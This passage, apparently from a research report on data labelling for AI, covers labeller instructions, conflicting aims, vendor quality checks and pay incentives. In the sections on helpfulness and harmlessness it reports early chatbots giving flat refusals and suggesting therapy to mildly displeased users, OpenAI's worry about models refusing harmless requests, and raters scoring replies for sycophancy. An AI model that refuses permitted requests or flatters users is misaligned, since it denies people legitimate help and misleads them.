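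Missing context doesn't explain the gap either. The researchers told another group of workers roughly why they were being asked the factual questions, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Their labels still differed from the verdicts. For comments, the share of items with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%. Many crowdworkers want to know the purpose of a confusing task, but telling them the purpose in general terms evidently doesn't make them answer as they would if they were enforcing the rule.

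Balagopalan and colleagues trained some models on the factual labels and others on the verdicts, then tested both against people's verdicts on new items. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. The loss was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For the forum comments, training a small model on verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the factual labels and switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

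These comparisons assume that the workers' verdicts are the right target. A school with a strict sugar limit might prefer the factual labels, because it doesn't want labellers to forgive a dessert that is slightly too sweet. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which method is correct in general. They found that the choice changes the labels, so a client that asks for facts because they seem more objective may end up with a system that judges more harshly than people would.

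This distinction is separate from the one between opinion and policy. Balagopalan and colleagues classify both of Röttger and colleagues' approaches as factual, because even the question about "criteria for hate speech" asks what a post is, not whether its author broke a rule. By that reasoning, a social network could write excellent guidelines, get high agreement among labellers and still collect stricter labels than its moderators would give when deciding whether to remove a post.

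### Whose mistake is it?

Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) argue in *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine* that clients, who tend to blame labellers for bad labels, overlook the researchers who designed the task. They place known causes of bad labels on a spectrum, with the researchers' responsibilities at one end (bad instructions, low pay, a poor interface) and the labellers' at the other (carelessness, shortcuts, using AI without permission). Causes that neither side can fully control, such as the ambiguity of language, fall in between.

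They give two invented examples. In one, researchers ask for annotations that "represent a good output from a chatbot" and explain nothing else. The labels are inconsistent because labellers can only guess what the researchers want. In the other, the instructions clearly forbid the use of ChatGPT, and some labellers use it anyway. Better instructions would solve only the first problem. But the two problems can look the same, because a labeller with the vague instructions might consult ChatGPT in good faith, thinking that this is how to find a good chatbot output.

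Zhu and Rzeszotarski trace many such failures to a mismatch in agency, their term for a labeller's freedom to decide how to do the work. A client may intend to leave no freedom but write rules with gaps, which the labellers then have to fill themselves. The client sees this as disobedience and looks for "better" workers when it should revise the task.

This is a position paper without new measurements, but the experiment on hate speech supports part of its argument. Twenty people read that a post should meet certain criteria but received only a short definition, so they fell back on their own views. Their kappa was 0.15, compared with 0.78 for twenty similar people who had proper guidelines. A client that looked only at the lower figure might have dismissed everyone in the first group.

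### Helpful, truthful and harmless

Chatbot developers usually want answers that are helpful, true and harmless. These aims are compatible most of the time, but they can conflict. Suppose a user asks how to open the lock on a neighbour's shed. One answer gives clear steps, and another declines and suggests talking to the neighbour. A labeller who has to pick the better answer needs to know whether helpfulness or avoiding harm comes first.

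OpenAI gave its labellers two different orders of priority in one project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors from the freelance platform Upwork and from Scale AI. When the contractors labelled training data, OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". An answer that was more helpful but less truthful than another would probably have won during training and lost in the evaluation.

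OpenAI's researchers said that putting safety first in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. One problem was that the model might learn to refuse harmless requests. Another was that customers might need different rules on refusal, because different uses carry different risks.

The instructions for the final evaluation were more elaborate than a ranking. Labellers were generally to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer, but to choose the more helpful one if three conditions held:

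1. It was much more helpful.
2. It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The subject wasn't a high-stakes one such as medicine, law, therapy or loan applications.

Suppose a labeller is comparing two answers about repotting an orchid. One explains every step but gets the plant's country of origin slightly wrong, while the other has no errors but doesn't explain how to do the repotting. The labeller should prefer the first because it meets all three conditions. If the question is about a tenant's notice period, the third condition isn't met, and the labeller should prefer the accurate answer even if it is much less useful.

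Another rule covered answers that were equally helpful but harmful or untrue in different ways. Labellers had to give the lower rank to the answer more likely to harm the user, and call it a tie if they couldn't tell. For borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

These instructions settle many conflicts in advance, but the words "much" and "slightly" still require labellers to weigh one aim against another. OpenAI told labellers to use their "best judgment" where the instructions didn't settle a conflict, and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

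The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired from the same suppliers without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The unscreened group's higher agreement is slightly odd, because OpenAI had selected the first group partly for agreeing with its own researchers. The company didn't test the same labellers with and without an order of priority, so we can't tell from either figure how much having one helped.

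A stated priority keeps the labeller from facing a conflict of roles, because she knows what to do in each phase even if the phases contradict each other. The client still has a conflict, because it trains the model on one set of preferences and then judges it by another.

### Separate tasks for separate aims

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes another design, in which Anthropic gave crowdworkers two tasks with almost the same interface. In one, they asked the model for help and picked the more helpful of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful (red teaming) and picked the *more harmful* response, which Anthropic then treated as the worse one. Crowdworkers made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

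Anthropic's workers didn't have to weigh help against harm in a single answer. Anthropic otherwise largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, although it told them that lying isn't helpful. It hoped that varied opinions from many people would be worth as much as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

The workers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers about 63% of the time, which the company called poor. If the better answer was equally likely to appear in either position on the screen, chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa, which corrects for chance, would be about 0.26. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, Anthropic used descriptive labelling for a prescriptive purpose, because it wanted an assistant with particular qualities but collected the workers' own ideas of those qualities. That probably explains some of the disagreement, and some may also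 have come from pairs of answers that were about equally good.

The project includes the clearest report of workers being confused by two aims. In early trials of a different version, workers had to provoke harmful behaviour and then choose the *least* harmful response. Each instruction makes sense separately, but a worker who has spent ten minutes trying to get a model to produce an insult may choose the insult when it appears. Anthropic found that some workers were confused and that the task often led to errors in the data, though it didn't publish an error rate. The problem arose even with a single client and unchanged instructions.

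Having labellers choose the more harmful response avoided this confusion but caused trouble in training. The model learned from the labels what to avoid, but not how to reply well to a harmful request. A flat refusal was enough for a high harmlessness score. Some early models overdid this and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Anthropic would have preferred a model that explained why a request was harmful and tried to talk the user out of it, much as a hostage negotiator would, but its crowdworkers had never had the chance to reward that behaviour consistently.

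Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training. This meant that an engineer setting the mixture now weighed the two aims, instead of a crowdworker comparing two answers. That may well be better, as long as the engineer realises she is making the decision. The researchers advised others to have workers choose the *better* response in conversations about harm, and to give them clearer instructions to deal with the confusion.

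Later that year, Anthropic relied even less on human labellers. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), it trained the initial model on people's ratings of helpfulness and used an AI system to give feedback on harmlessness. This means labellers don't have to judge harmlessness, but whoever writes the AI system's principles has to decide what counts as harm and how much helpfulness to give up to avoid it.

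### Newer scoring criteria

There is little public evidence on how large developers rank these aims today. Leaked rules and contractors' accounts reveal individual criteria but seldom show which takes priority. In September 2026, International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* relayed reporting by the news site 404 Media on Project Lily, in which contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and score the replies. Their criteria include whether a reply is too sycophantic (too eager to flatter or agree) and whether it treats the chatbot as human. A grieving user may find a sycophantic reply very helpful, so the old conflict persists in a new form. The report doesn't include guidance on how contractors should resolve it.

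The same documents describe a client that limits role clarity on purpose. Reviewers look for contractors who secretly use AI, but their instructions forbid them to tell a contractor why they suspect her, because she could then hide her AI use better. As a result, an honest contractor whose writing style seems suspicious can't find out what to change.

Academic projects publish more, and one of them studied labelling with undefined aims. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students assessed 720 conversations from Anthropic's dataset, half from the helpfulness task and half from the harmlessness task. The researchers asked about "quality" and deliberately let the students decide what it meant. Each student rated individual responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between two responses.

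When the researchers converted a student's ratings into preferences, these matched the student's direct choices 60% of the time. Two different students choosing between the same responses agreed 59% of the time. The gap was a little wider in kappa, which also gave partial credit for near misses, at 0.50 for the same student and 0.40 for different students. Still, answers differed almost as much between formats as between students.

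Only about a quarter of the items on which two students strongly disagreed in one format also caused strong disagreement in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the design of the task than on the items. However, some people change their answers even when they repeat the same format. The study doesn't report how often the students did this, so it probably overstates the effect of the format.

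Whether labellers rated answers singly or compared them may have mattered more because quality was undefined. Someone rating a single answer can give it a 4 for being clear, but when she sees it beside a safer answer, she may think about harm. If nobody has told her whether clarity or avoiding harm comes first, neither judgment is a mistake.

Other recent projects give written criteria to an AI judge and use people to check it. *NormGym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can work out unwritten social rules, used GPT-5.6 Sol to score 70,000 statements of what an agent thought the rule was. The judge had a seven-point rubric, with instructions to assess the content of the rule and ignore phrasing and expressed confidence. These instructions put content ahead of presentation, so that a confident but wrong statement does not score well.

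Thirty people then read the same rubric and rated how much they agreed with the judge's scores. They generally agreed, but they had already seen each score and the judge's reasons for it. Accepting a score is easier than arriving at it independently, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the rubric would lead people to the same scores.

### When the rules change

OpenAI repeatedly changed its instructions to labellers during the InstructGPT project, as its researchers worked out what they wanted to measure and found confusing or inconsistent passages. At one stage, labellers marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output, and instead asked about more specific things, such as sexual or violent content. Because of such changes, the published data include some features for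 only some groups of prompts.

These changes probably improved the instructions, but they also meant that labellers answered different questions in different months. A "not harmful" label from before the change can't replace the separate answers about sex, violence and insults that labellers gave afterwards.

In December 2024, Google made a more controversial change, this time to the guidelines for contractors who rated answers by Gemini, its chatbot. The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Under the old version, they were to skip prompts for which they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or mathematics. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report on internal guidance, the new version read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge."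 Raters were to assess the parts they understood and note that the subject was outside their knowledge. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form.

Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* describes a change that Google made and GlobalLogic announced. A rater without a scientific background could previously skip a specialised question about cardiology, but now had to rate the answer. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to improve accuracy by passing the prompt to somebody better qualified.

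Google replied that raters also judge style and format, that they would rate only what they understood, and that individual ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. These claims may all be true. A rater with no medical training can notice that an answer about heart failure is badly organised, but her job also included judging truthfulness. If her rating is averaged with a cardiologist's, a clearly written but dangerous answer could score well. The risk is smaller if Google separates ratings of format from ratings of truth and takes raters' notes into account. The reports don't establish whether it does.

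The change also makes ratings harder to compare over time. Non-specialists, who would often have left a difficult cardiology answer unrated under the old rule, now give it a partial rating. If Gemini's average score rose in January, the model might have improved, or non-specialists might have started giving good marks to answers they couldn't check. No published study compares the ratings from before and after the change.

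Raters had faced a similar tension when the chatbot was still called Bard. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes guidelines that let them grade some answers using existing knowledge or a quick web search, without a "rigorous fact check". In one training example, raters had to judge whether advice on the dosage of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, was helpful and true, but the guidelines didn't require a check that would establish whether it was true.

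A rater who finds such instructions contradictory may not know who should resolve the contradiction. Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors* reports that after more than 200 contractors on Google's AI projects were laid off in 2025, Google said they were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those companies were responsible for their working conditions. Employing raters is separate from controlling their guidelines, but a rater has to deal with both companies. If Google writes a rule that makes her ratings worse, her manager at the contracting company may have no authority to change it.

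### Two rulebooks at once

Two sets of rules can also remain in force together by design, as with Facebook's public Community Standards and the more exact, unpublished Implementation Standards for its moderators. Röttger and colleagues mention a 300-page set of moderators' guidelines that a whistleblower shared in March 2021.

Detailed internal rules are a reasonable way to get thousands of people to make consistent decisions, and the hate speech experiment suggests that they can work. But they can also differ from the public standard. In a hypothetical case, the public standard bans pictures that glorify violence, while the internal rules require moderators to remove every picture with a visible wound. Moderators would then have to remove a photographer's picture of an injured protester, posted to document police brutality, even though the public standard allows it.

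If the moderator knows that her quality analyst marks by the internal rules, she has little doubt about what to do, though her own judgement may still conflict with the policy. The photographer, however, can't find the rule that led to the removal. If Facebook trains a model on the moderator's decisions, the model learns the unpublished rule.

Röttger and colleagues regard visibility as one of the main benefits of prescriptive labelling, since outsiders can read the guidelines and challenge the view they contain. Outsiders cannot do this if the rulebook is unpublished, though keeping it private may make the rules harder for users to evade.

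Long guidelines are also a problem because, as Röttger and colleagues note, labellers need time to look things up in them. The Nairobi moderators said under oath that their targets left as little as 29 seconds per item. If their rules were close to 300 pages long, they must have relied on memory for most decisions. After an update, a moderator working from memory may apply the old rule for days without noticing. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, or whether moderators with two rulebooks make more mistakes than moderators with one.

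### Priorities, separate tasks and dated rules

When aims conflict, the simplest remedy is to rank them. This works best when the client also says how much loss on one aim is acceptable for a given gain on another, as OpenAI tried to do. If the client says only that harmlessness always comes before helpfulness, a labeller has to prefer a useless answer to an excellent one that carries a trivial risk.

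Separate tasks suit aims that people can judge independently. For example, a cardiologist could assess whether Gemini's answer is true while a generalist assesses whether it is readable. The client pays for two ratings and still has to combine them, but it can change the weights later without relabelling anything. It couldn't do that if each labeller had merged truth and readability into a single score. Anthropic's experience suggests checking in advance that each task shows the model what to do as well as what to avoid.

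When instructions change, the obvious remedy is to date every version and store the version number with each label. Suppose a client has 10,000 chatbot answers to label. After 5,000 have been labelled, the client decides that medical advice is unsafe unless it tells the user when to see a doctor. If the new rule changes the correct label for 6% of answers, about 300 of the first 5,000 labels are now wrong. Version numbers let the client recheck the medical answers among those 5,000. Otherwise it may have to search all 10,000, because it can't tell which labellers kept using the old rule after the announcement.

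The client also has to update its gold items on the same day. Otherwise a labeller who follows the new rule will fail the test, and one who never read the announcement will pass. The quality analysts have to switch to the new rule that day too. "Victoria", the contractor whose rubrics kept changing, would have needed to know both the latest version and the one her reviewers were using.

These remedies are sensible, but there is little direct evidence that they work. None of these projects randomly assigned some labellers to dated instructions and others to undated ones, or compared a ranking of aims with no ranking. The experiments on opinion, policy, facts and verdicts show that the client's question matters a great deal, so the remedies probably help, but the experiments don't show by how much.

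### The price of a single rule

A clear rule can also make labellers agree by excluding a reasonable point of view. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one view for the guidelines risks disregarding minorities who had no part in writing them. They cite studies in which non-Black labellers were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If a guideline's writers share that tendency, labellers who follow it will label harmless posts as abuse and still have a high kappa, a measure of agreement between labellers.

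One response to conflicting aims is to leave the rule vague so that labellers can use their own judgement. This preserves disagreement, but the client can't interpret it, because a labeller who is given a short definition and marks a post as hateful may be saying what she believes or guessing what the client wants. Taking a majority vote then removes the minority's view anyway.

Studying the disagreement before writing the rule makes more sense, because people disagree about some things more than others. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which views on sexually explicit language varied strongly, while people in all of them regarded support for mass murder as very harmful. A client could collect opinions on a small sample, find the kinds of post that divide people and consult the groups most affected before deciding on those. It could then give labellers a single rule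 for the full dataset.

Even a small sample of posts requires many labels, because it may take dozens or hundreds of people to represent opinion on one post. Röttger and colleagues describe one project that recruited 641 labellers for 15 examples. At 100 people per post, a survey of 500 posts needs 50,000 labels, enough to label 25,000 posts twice.

The objection is weaker where the client must act in one way. A social network has to remove a post or leave it up, and users would have good reason to complain if the outcome depended on which moderator saw it. The dispute there should be about who writes the rule and how people can challenge it. The objection is stronger for chatbots, because a developer can let users choose between styles of answer, and a single definition of a good answer discards information the developer could have used.

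Labellers should also have a way to say that a rule is wrong without disobeying it. The Indian labeller who thought that separating dry grass from gravel was pointless said so, and his superiors called him lazy. A client could instead ask on the same screen whether the item breaks the policy and whether the labeller agrees with the policy in that case. Asking both would take longer, and the second question might influence the answer to the first. Balagopalan and colleagues found that the order of the questions made no significant difference when workers gave both facts and verdicts, which is mildly encouraging, but they didn't ask workers what they thought of the rules.

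## What is lost when labelling passes through several companies?

A company between a client and its labellers can explain an instruction well, shorten it or get it wrong. It can also correct the labels before the client sees them, which is a large part of what vendors sell.

The best measurements come from an experiment in which four vendors and a crowd of independent workers labelled the same pictures. The vendors' labels were far better than the independent workers', but the vendors' internal checks improved them less than a client might expect. Everyone worked from the client's own slides, so the experiment couldn't measure what is lost when companies pass instructions along. Researchers have described many such losses from interviews and fieldwork, but haven't measured them.

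### Four vendors and a crowd

For *Quality Assured*, researchers used four labelling companies and Amazon Mechanical Turk to have people outline every surgical instrument in 234 frames from videos of keyhole surgery. Over the whole project, the companies supplied 216 labellers and 34 quality assurance (QA) workers, and 708 people took part through Mechanical Turk. Each of these crowdworkers had already completed more than 5,000 tasks and had an approval rate of 98%.

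Each company outlined every frame four times with each of three sets of slides, and so did the crowd:

- Short text: seven slides with 168 words.
- Longer text: ten slides with 446 words, including counterexamples and some rare cases.
- Longer text with pictures: 16 slides with 961 words.

The companies didn't know the work was research. A software firm that handles many labelling projects placed it among its ordinary orders, so two companies separated the researchers from the vendors' labellers.

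About 20% of the images labelled on Mechanical Turk were spam, meaning deliberately poor work submitted for the money. The companies produced no spam. Labellers also made severe errors, such as missing an instrument or outlining something that wasn't one. The share of images without severe errors was more than twice as high at every company as on Mechanical Turk.

The companies were also cheaper, even with QA included. They charged between 24.5% and 81.5% of what the same images cost on Mechanical Turk. The paper's median figure of 61.1% is ambiguous. According to the text, the companies were 61.1% cheaper, which would put the median cost at about 39% of Mechanical Turk's, but the chart caption could mean that the median cost was 61.1% of Mechanical Turk's. Both readings fit the range.

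Part of the gap in quality may have other causes. The crowd used different labelling software, and each crowdworker outlined four images while each company labeller outlined 72 and had time to improve. The gap in cost depends partly on what the researchers chose to pay the crowd. Still, the result counts against the idea that a company between client and labeller must make the labels worse.

### What the vendors' checks added

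At each company, a QA worker reviewed every image and changed whatever seemed wrong before delivery. Clients normally receive only the corrected version, but the software firm saved both for the researchers.

With either of the longer sets of slides, QA left the median overlap with the reference outlines unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. With the short text, QA also made no substantial difference. The table shows the percentage of images with severe errors before and after QA.

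| | Short text | Longer text | Longer text with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 18 → 17 | 20 → 20 | 10 → 10 |
| Company 2 | 22 → 28 | 19 → 13 | 14 → 11 |
| Company 3 | 21 → 19 | 25 → 17 | 16 → 12 |
| Company 4 | 18 → 17 | 12 → 12 | 9 → 9 |

An average of 20% of images across the four companies had severe errors when labellers used the short text and nobody checked their work. Adding QA left this figure at 20%, while giving labellers the slides with pictures lowered it to 12% without any QA. The researchers conclude that clients should improve their instructions before they pay for QA.

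That is good advice for a client with poor instructions, but the paper slightly undersells QA when it calls the reductions in severe errors marginal. With the longer text, QA removed about a third of these errors at Companies 2 and 3, which brought them about as low as the pictures did without QA. The median doesn't show this because the typical image hardly needed correcting, scoring at least 0.98 out of 1 before QA on a measure of how closely the outlines followed the reference. The improvement was among the worst images. At Company 2, with the longer text, QA raised the score that separates the worst quarter of images from the rest from 0.66 to 0.92.

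QA workers had the same slides as the labellers, so they could enforce a rule only if the client had written it down. The short text defines an instrument as a long, rigid object that is inside the patient and moved from outside. The longer text excludes needles, because the surgeon holds them with another instrument. A QA worker who had only the short text could reasonably add an outline round a needle that the labeller had correctly ignored. Something like this may explain why QA at Company 2 raised severe errors from 22% to 28%, though the paper doesn't give the cause.

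The number of corrections is a poor guide to their value. QA workers at Company 1 changed about one in three images and made almost no difference to severe errors. QA workers at Company 4 changed about one in ten, and the company had the fewest severe errors with both of the longer sets of slides.

Checkers may also have little more experience than the people they check. At the Indian firms that Wang and colleagues studied, labellers typically became quality analysts after about six months, and one after three. These firms may differ in kind from those in the surgical experiment, whose researchers describe the QA workers as experienced.

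The researchers didn't answer the companies' questions about what the slides meant, because answering one company would have given it an advantage over the others. This was sensible in an experiment, but it removed the usual way for a vendor to find out what its client wants. On an ordinary project, a QA worker who was unsure about needles could try to ask. The experiment may therefore underestimate what checking adds when workers can ask questions.

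In a larger round with 4,050 frames, the researchers found that QA was more likely to improve the labelling of images in which instruments were too dark, crossed each other or were partly out of sight. They suggest training software to find such images so that QA workers can concentrate on them. In all these cases the first labeller may not have seen something, and a second person can help with that much more than with a missing rule.

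The experiment covers only one kind of image, and the researchers always tested the short text first and the pictures last so that the better instructions wouldn't influence the earlier rounds. They left at least ten days between rounds, and each labeller saw only one set of instructions. But the companies, and perhaps their QA workers, could have learned from the earlier rounds, which would make the pictures look more effective than they are. Practice probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since labellers at Companies 1 and 3 made more severe errors in the second round than in the first.

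### Instructions that change on the way

In the car industry, a manufacturer may order a camera system from a large supplier, which buys the labelled data from a smaller one. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues held 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe. The companies included a car manufacturer and suppliers at two levels.

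One interviewee said that manufacturers don't always share their requirements directly with suppliers, and that the instructions are "incomplete or altered" by the time they reach labellers. Another, who works at a labelling firm, said the firm often revises clients' guidelines because labellers shouldn't have to read 140 pages.

These may be two views of the same practice. Suppose a vendor cuts 140 pages of rules to 20. The labellers will find the rules easier to use, but someone at the vendor has decided what to leave out, and the client may not know.

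Small changes to instructions add up over several hand-offs. If a guideline has 100 rules and each of three hand-offs drops or garbles 5% of those that remain, about 86 reach the labeller intact. A QA worker with the same version can check labels against those 86 but can't tell that the other 14 are missing or garbled. The 5% figure is invented, because the study doesn't measure how much instructions change.

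Labellers can also end up not knowing what the data is for. A machine-learning expert at a supplier reported that labellers often say they could do better if they knew. On one project, the guideline required labelling "relevant" pedestrians but didn't define them strictly, and people disagreed about whether someone on a scooter was relevant. Knowing the purpose might have helped. Another project used a list of classes from the United States that didn't include trams.

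Keeping the work inside one company doesn't solve all of this. An expert at the car manufacturer said that teams that label their own data may explain the details in meetings and never write them down, so people forget them. A vendor at least needs written instructions before it can start, even if it later rewrites them.

Saeeda and colleagues sorted the interviewees' complaints into 18 recurring types. Missing feedback, insufficient guidance and ambiguous instructions were among the most common, but the problems experts mention most often don't necessarily cause the most labelling errors. The list also mixes faults in the labels, such as a wrong class, with possible causes, such as poor hand-offs, so it doesn't show how many faults each cause produces. Saeeda and colleagues leave that to future research.

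Some of the evidence is also second-hand. The remark about altered instructions came from a university researcher, and the interviewees who described what labellers don't know were specialists, not ordinary labellers. The study is useful as a list of things to check on a project, and four practitioners who reviewed it had a similar view.

### How a client's wish becomes a category

Vendors sometimes carry out a client's instructions so faithfully that nobody asks whether they make sense. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) describe several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two labelling companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia. They conducted 24 interviews, some with managers at larger vendors and staff at a Berlin company that uses labelled images.

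One of the Sofia company's clients wanted labels for a mobile phone facial recognition system and emailed a short list of instructions. Labellers had to draw a box round each face and choose a sex, an age group and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican.

The list had no separate entry for people from the Middle East, although about 98% of the company's workers were refugees from there. A labeller who saw a photograph of someone from the Middle East had to pick the closest category, unless the client meant "Caucasian" to include Middle Eastern people. Yet Ali, who managed the project, called it easy and said nobody had asked him about it.

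A lack of questions is weak evidence that instructions are clear. Each labeller may have decided on her own how to label the faces that were hard to classify, perhaps differently from her colleagues. Eva, the company's founder, said the company usually followed the client's decisions. An intern there thought clients might prefer a vendor that didn't ask too many questions. A few lines in an email could therefore determine how a phone classifies people, without anyone discussing whether the categories were suitable.

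In Buenos Aires, a potential client choosing between several vendors asked each to count and classify the vehicles that drove into a petrol station, but gave no categories. Three labellers, a reviewer, a team leader and a QA analyst watched the first hour of video together. They agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks. They weren't sure whether ambulances and police cars needed their own categories.

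The team had unusual freedom but used it mainly to guess what the client would value. The reviewer said they weren't used to so much ambiguity. Other vendors may well have guessed differently, and each could have been accurate by its own rules.

Miceli and colleagues use the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power to explain why the labellers accepted clients' categories. Symbolic power is the authority to impose a meaning that people then take to be natural. The labellers mostly saw the categories as obvious and believed that the client knew best. The researchers also argue that a long chain makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. Reviewers, QA analysts, managers and clients can all change what a label means, and some vendors pass part of a large project to another company. Generally, no one had recorded who decided what.

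The labellers' acceptance has a more ordinary explanation. A client pays for data that suits its product, so it naturally chooses the categories. Labellers with short deadlines also said that clear instructions and fewer classes made their work easier. Miceli and colleagues accept that standard categories aren't harmful in themselves.

The two companies weren't typical either. Both hired people from poor or vulnerable groups, and the researchers chose such companies partly because they expected tensions over power to be more visible there. Many of the labellers in Sofia spoke limited English, so a short answer such as "it's easy" may reflect what they could say in the language. The missing records are a problem whatever the labellers thought of the work. If a client later finds that its system misclassifies Middle Eastern faces, it won't be able to tell whether the original list, Ali's explanation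 or the labellers' guesses caused the errors.

### Clients who deal with labellers directly

A client can avoid these losses in transmission by posting tasks directly on a crowdwork platform. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 52 clients who had done so, 38 for research and 14 for commercial products. Most had used Mechanical Turk. No vendor could misunderstand their instructions, but the clients had only a vague idea of who would read them. Many pictured "the general public", and one admitted to having no idea.

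Few clients seem to have tested their tasks on workers in advance. Of those who explained how they estimated how long a task would take, 12 made a rough guess, nine asked colleagues to try it and three ran a formal trial with workers. Colleagues are a poor substitute for workers because they often know what the project is for and can fill gaps in the instructions without noticing.

The clients judged workers by whatever signs they could find, which Rothschild and colleagues call proxies. One client considered a past approval rate above 95% good, while another demanded 99%. The minimum number of completed tasks they required ranged from 50 to 1,000. Clients also looked at typing speed, patterns in the answers and agreement between workers, and some relied on instinct.

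Signs of low effort, such as speed, can count against a competent worker. Someone who draws boxes around objects in images for a living will finish much faster than a client who has drawn only a few for practice, so she may look as though she isn't trying.

In the interviews, the clients blamed "bad actors" for bad data but said little about the people who produced good data, and none described a worker as good. This fits Zhu and Rzeszotarski's argument that clients blame labellers for faults in the task.

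Clients do have some reason to be suspicious. Spam made up about a fifth of the surgical images from Mechanical Turk, even though the researchers had admitted only experienced workers. But a client who never talks to workers has trouble distinguishing a cheat from someone who misread an unclear rule. One client corresponded regularly with a few workers and learned something about their circumstances, but knew that these workers weren't typical.

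All 52 clients worked in the United States, and graduate students found many of them through personal contacts. The interviews covered clients' opinions and habits but did not measure the quality of the labels they received. They do show that a short chain does not guarantee mutual understanding. A vendor may distort a message, but it can also notice when a whole team is confused, which is much harder for a client who sees only anonymous answers.

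### One contact person

A vendor can offer its client a single contact person, who receives the instructions and is responsible for the results. *Quality Assured* suggests that this arrangement contributes to vendors' efficiency, but the experiment didn't test this. The researchers refused to explain the slides, so whatever the contact people contributed can't have included the client's own answers to labellers' questions.

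The fieldwork in Sofia gives better evidence that a go-between can make instructions clearer. A Spanish client wanted the damage to cars outlined in photographs. Eva dealt with the client, and Ali passed the instructions on to five labellers, translating into Arabic for those with little English. He answered questions online, looked at finished pictures every day, and called the labellers into the office if their outlines differed too much. Without him, five people working from home would each have had to interpret an English document, with no easy way to discover that they disagreed.

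But Ali didn't know why the client wanted the outlines, and said he hadn't asked. Eva had a rough idea that they were for an insurance claims app. Ali could repeat an instruction and make everyone follow it the same way. If a labeller had asked him whether to outline a patch of rust, he would have had to answer without knowing what the outlines were for, and all five labellers might have made the same mistake as a result.

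Instructions also pass down the chain more easily than objections pass up. Of the 25 Indian labellers whom Wang and colleagues interviewed, only one described a suggestion that the client had adopted, which was a magnifying-glass icon for its labelling tool. Other problems with tools were more serious. In some cases the client's guideline required an attribute that its tool didn't offer, so labellers couldn't follow the guideline.

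Information can also get lost between the contact person and the labellers. When a project was behind schedule, Indian firms sometimes added labellers halfway through and skipped their training, so the newcomers learned by sitting next to a colleague. A client's contact at such a firm may sincerely report that everyone has the latest rules while some labellers are working from what a colleague remembers.

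QA can hide misunderstandings too, even when it improves the labels. At Company 1 in the surgical experiment, QA workers changed about one image in three. Many of the changes may have been trivial, but in each case two people with the same slides drew different outlines. An ordinary client would have seen only the final outlines, so it would have had no reason to rewrite its instructions, and the vendor would have gone on correcting the same misunderstandings.

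The contact person does not work for the client either. The QA analyst in Buenos Aires hoped that useful quality statistics would persuade the client to buy more hours. That is not dishonest, but a vendor competing for a contract has a reason to settle awkward questions quietly and report the figures that make it look good.

On this evidence, a single contact person probably makes instructions clearer to labellers and conflicts harder for the client to see. None of these studies compared projects with one contact person to projects with several, so the size of either effect is unknown.

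A client can keep the contact person and still ask to see the disagreements. For a sample of items, it could request the labels from before and after QA, along with a list of labellers' questions, the answers, and who gave them. Miceli and colleagues recommend similar records of whose reasoning is behind the categories and who settled disputes, and they want clients to help keep them. In the surgical experiment, the software firm had to add an automatic export to recover the uncorrected outlines, so clients don't usually get this information, but vendors can provide it. If the records showed that labellers and QA workers kept disagreeing about needles, the client would probably do better to pay for a new rule about needles than for another round of checks.

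## How do pay, rejection and monitoring decide whose wishes prevail?

A labeller may never be told whether her client's wish for care comes before her vendor's wish for speed. She can work it out from which labels earn money, which ones the client rejects, how long she gets for each, and who is removed from the project. Whoever controls these decisions is likely to prevail, even if the written instructions favour someone else.

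Almost all the evidence is testimony from workers, in online comments, interviews, a union survey and journalism. It explains how pay and penalties steer people, but few of these sources include any analysis of the labels themselves.

### What a mistake has to cost

In an invented example, a vendor pays £0.20 per label, and 5% of the items are gold. A labeller can work fast or carefully.

| | Fast | Careful |
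|---|---|---|
| Labels per hour | 60 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 95% |
| Pay per hour | £12 | £8 |
| Wrong labels per hour | 12 | 2 |
| Gold items per hour | 3 | 2 |
| Expected gold failures per hour | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Taking care costs her £4 an hour and saves her half a gold failure. It therefore pays only if each failure costs her more than £8, the pay for 40 labels. In general:

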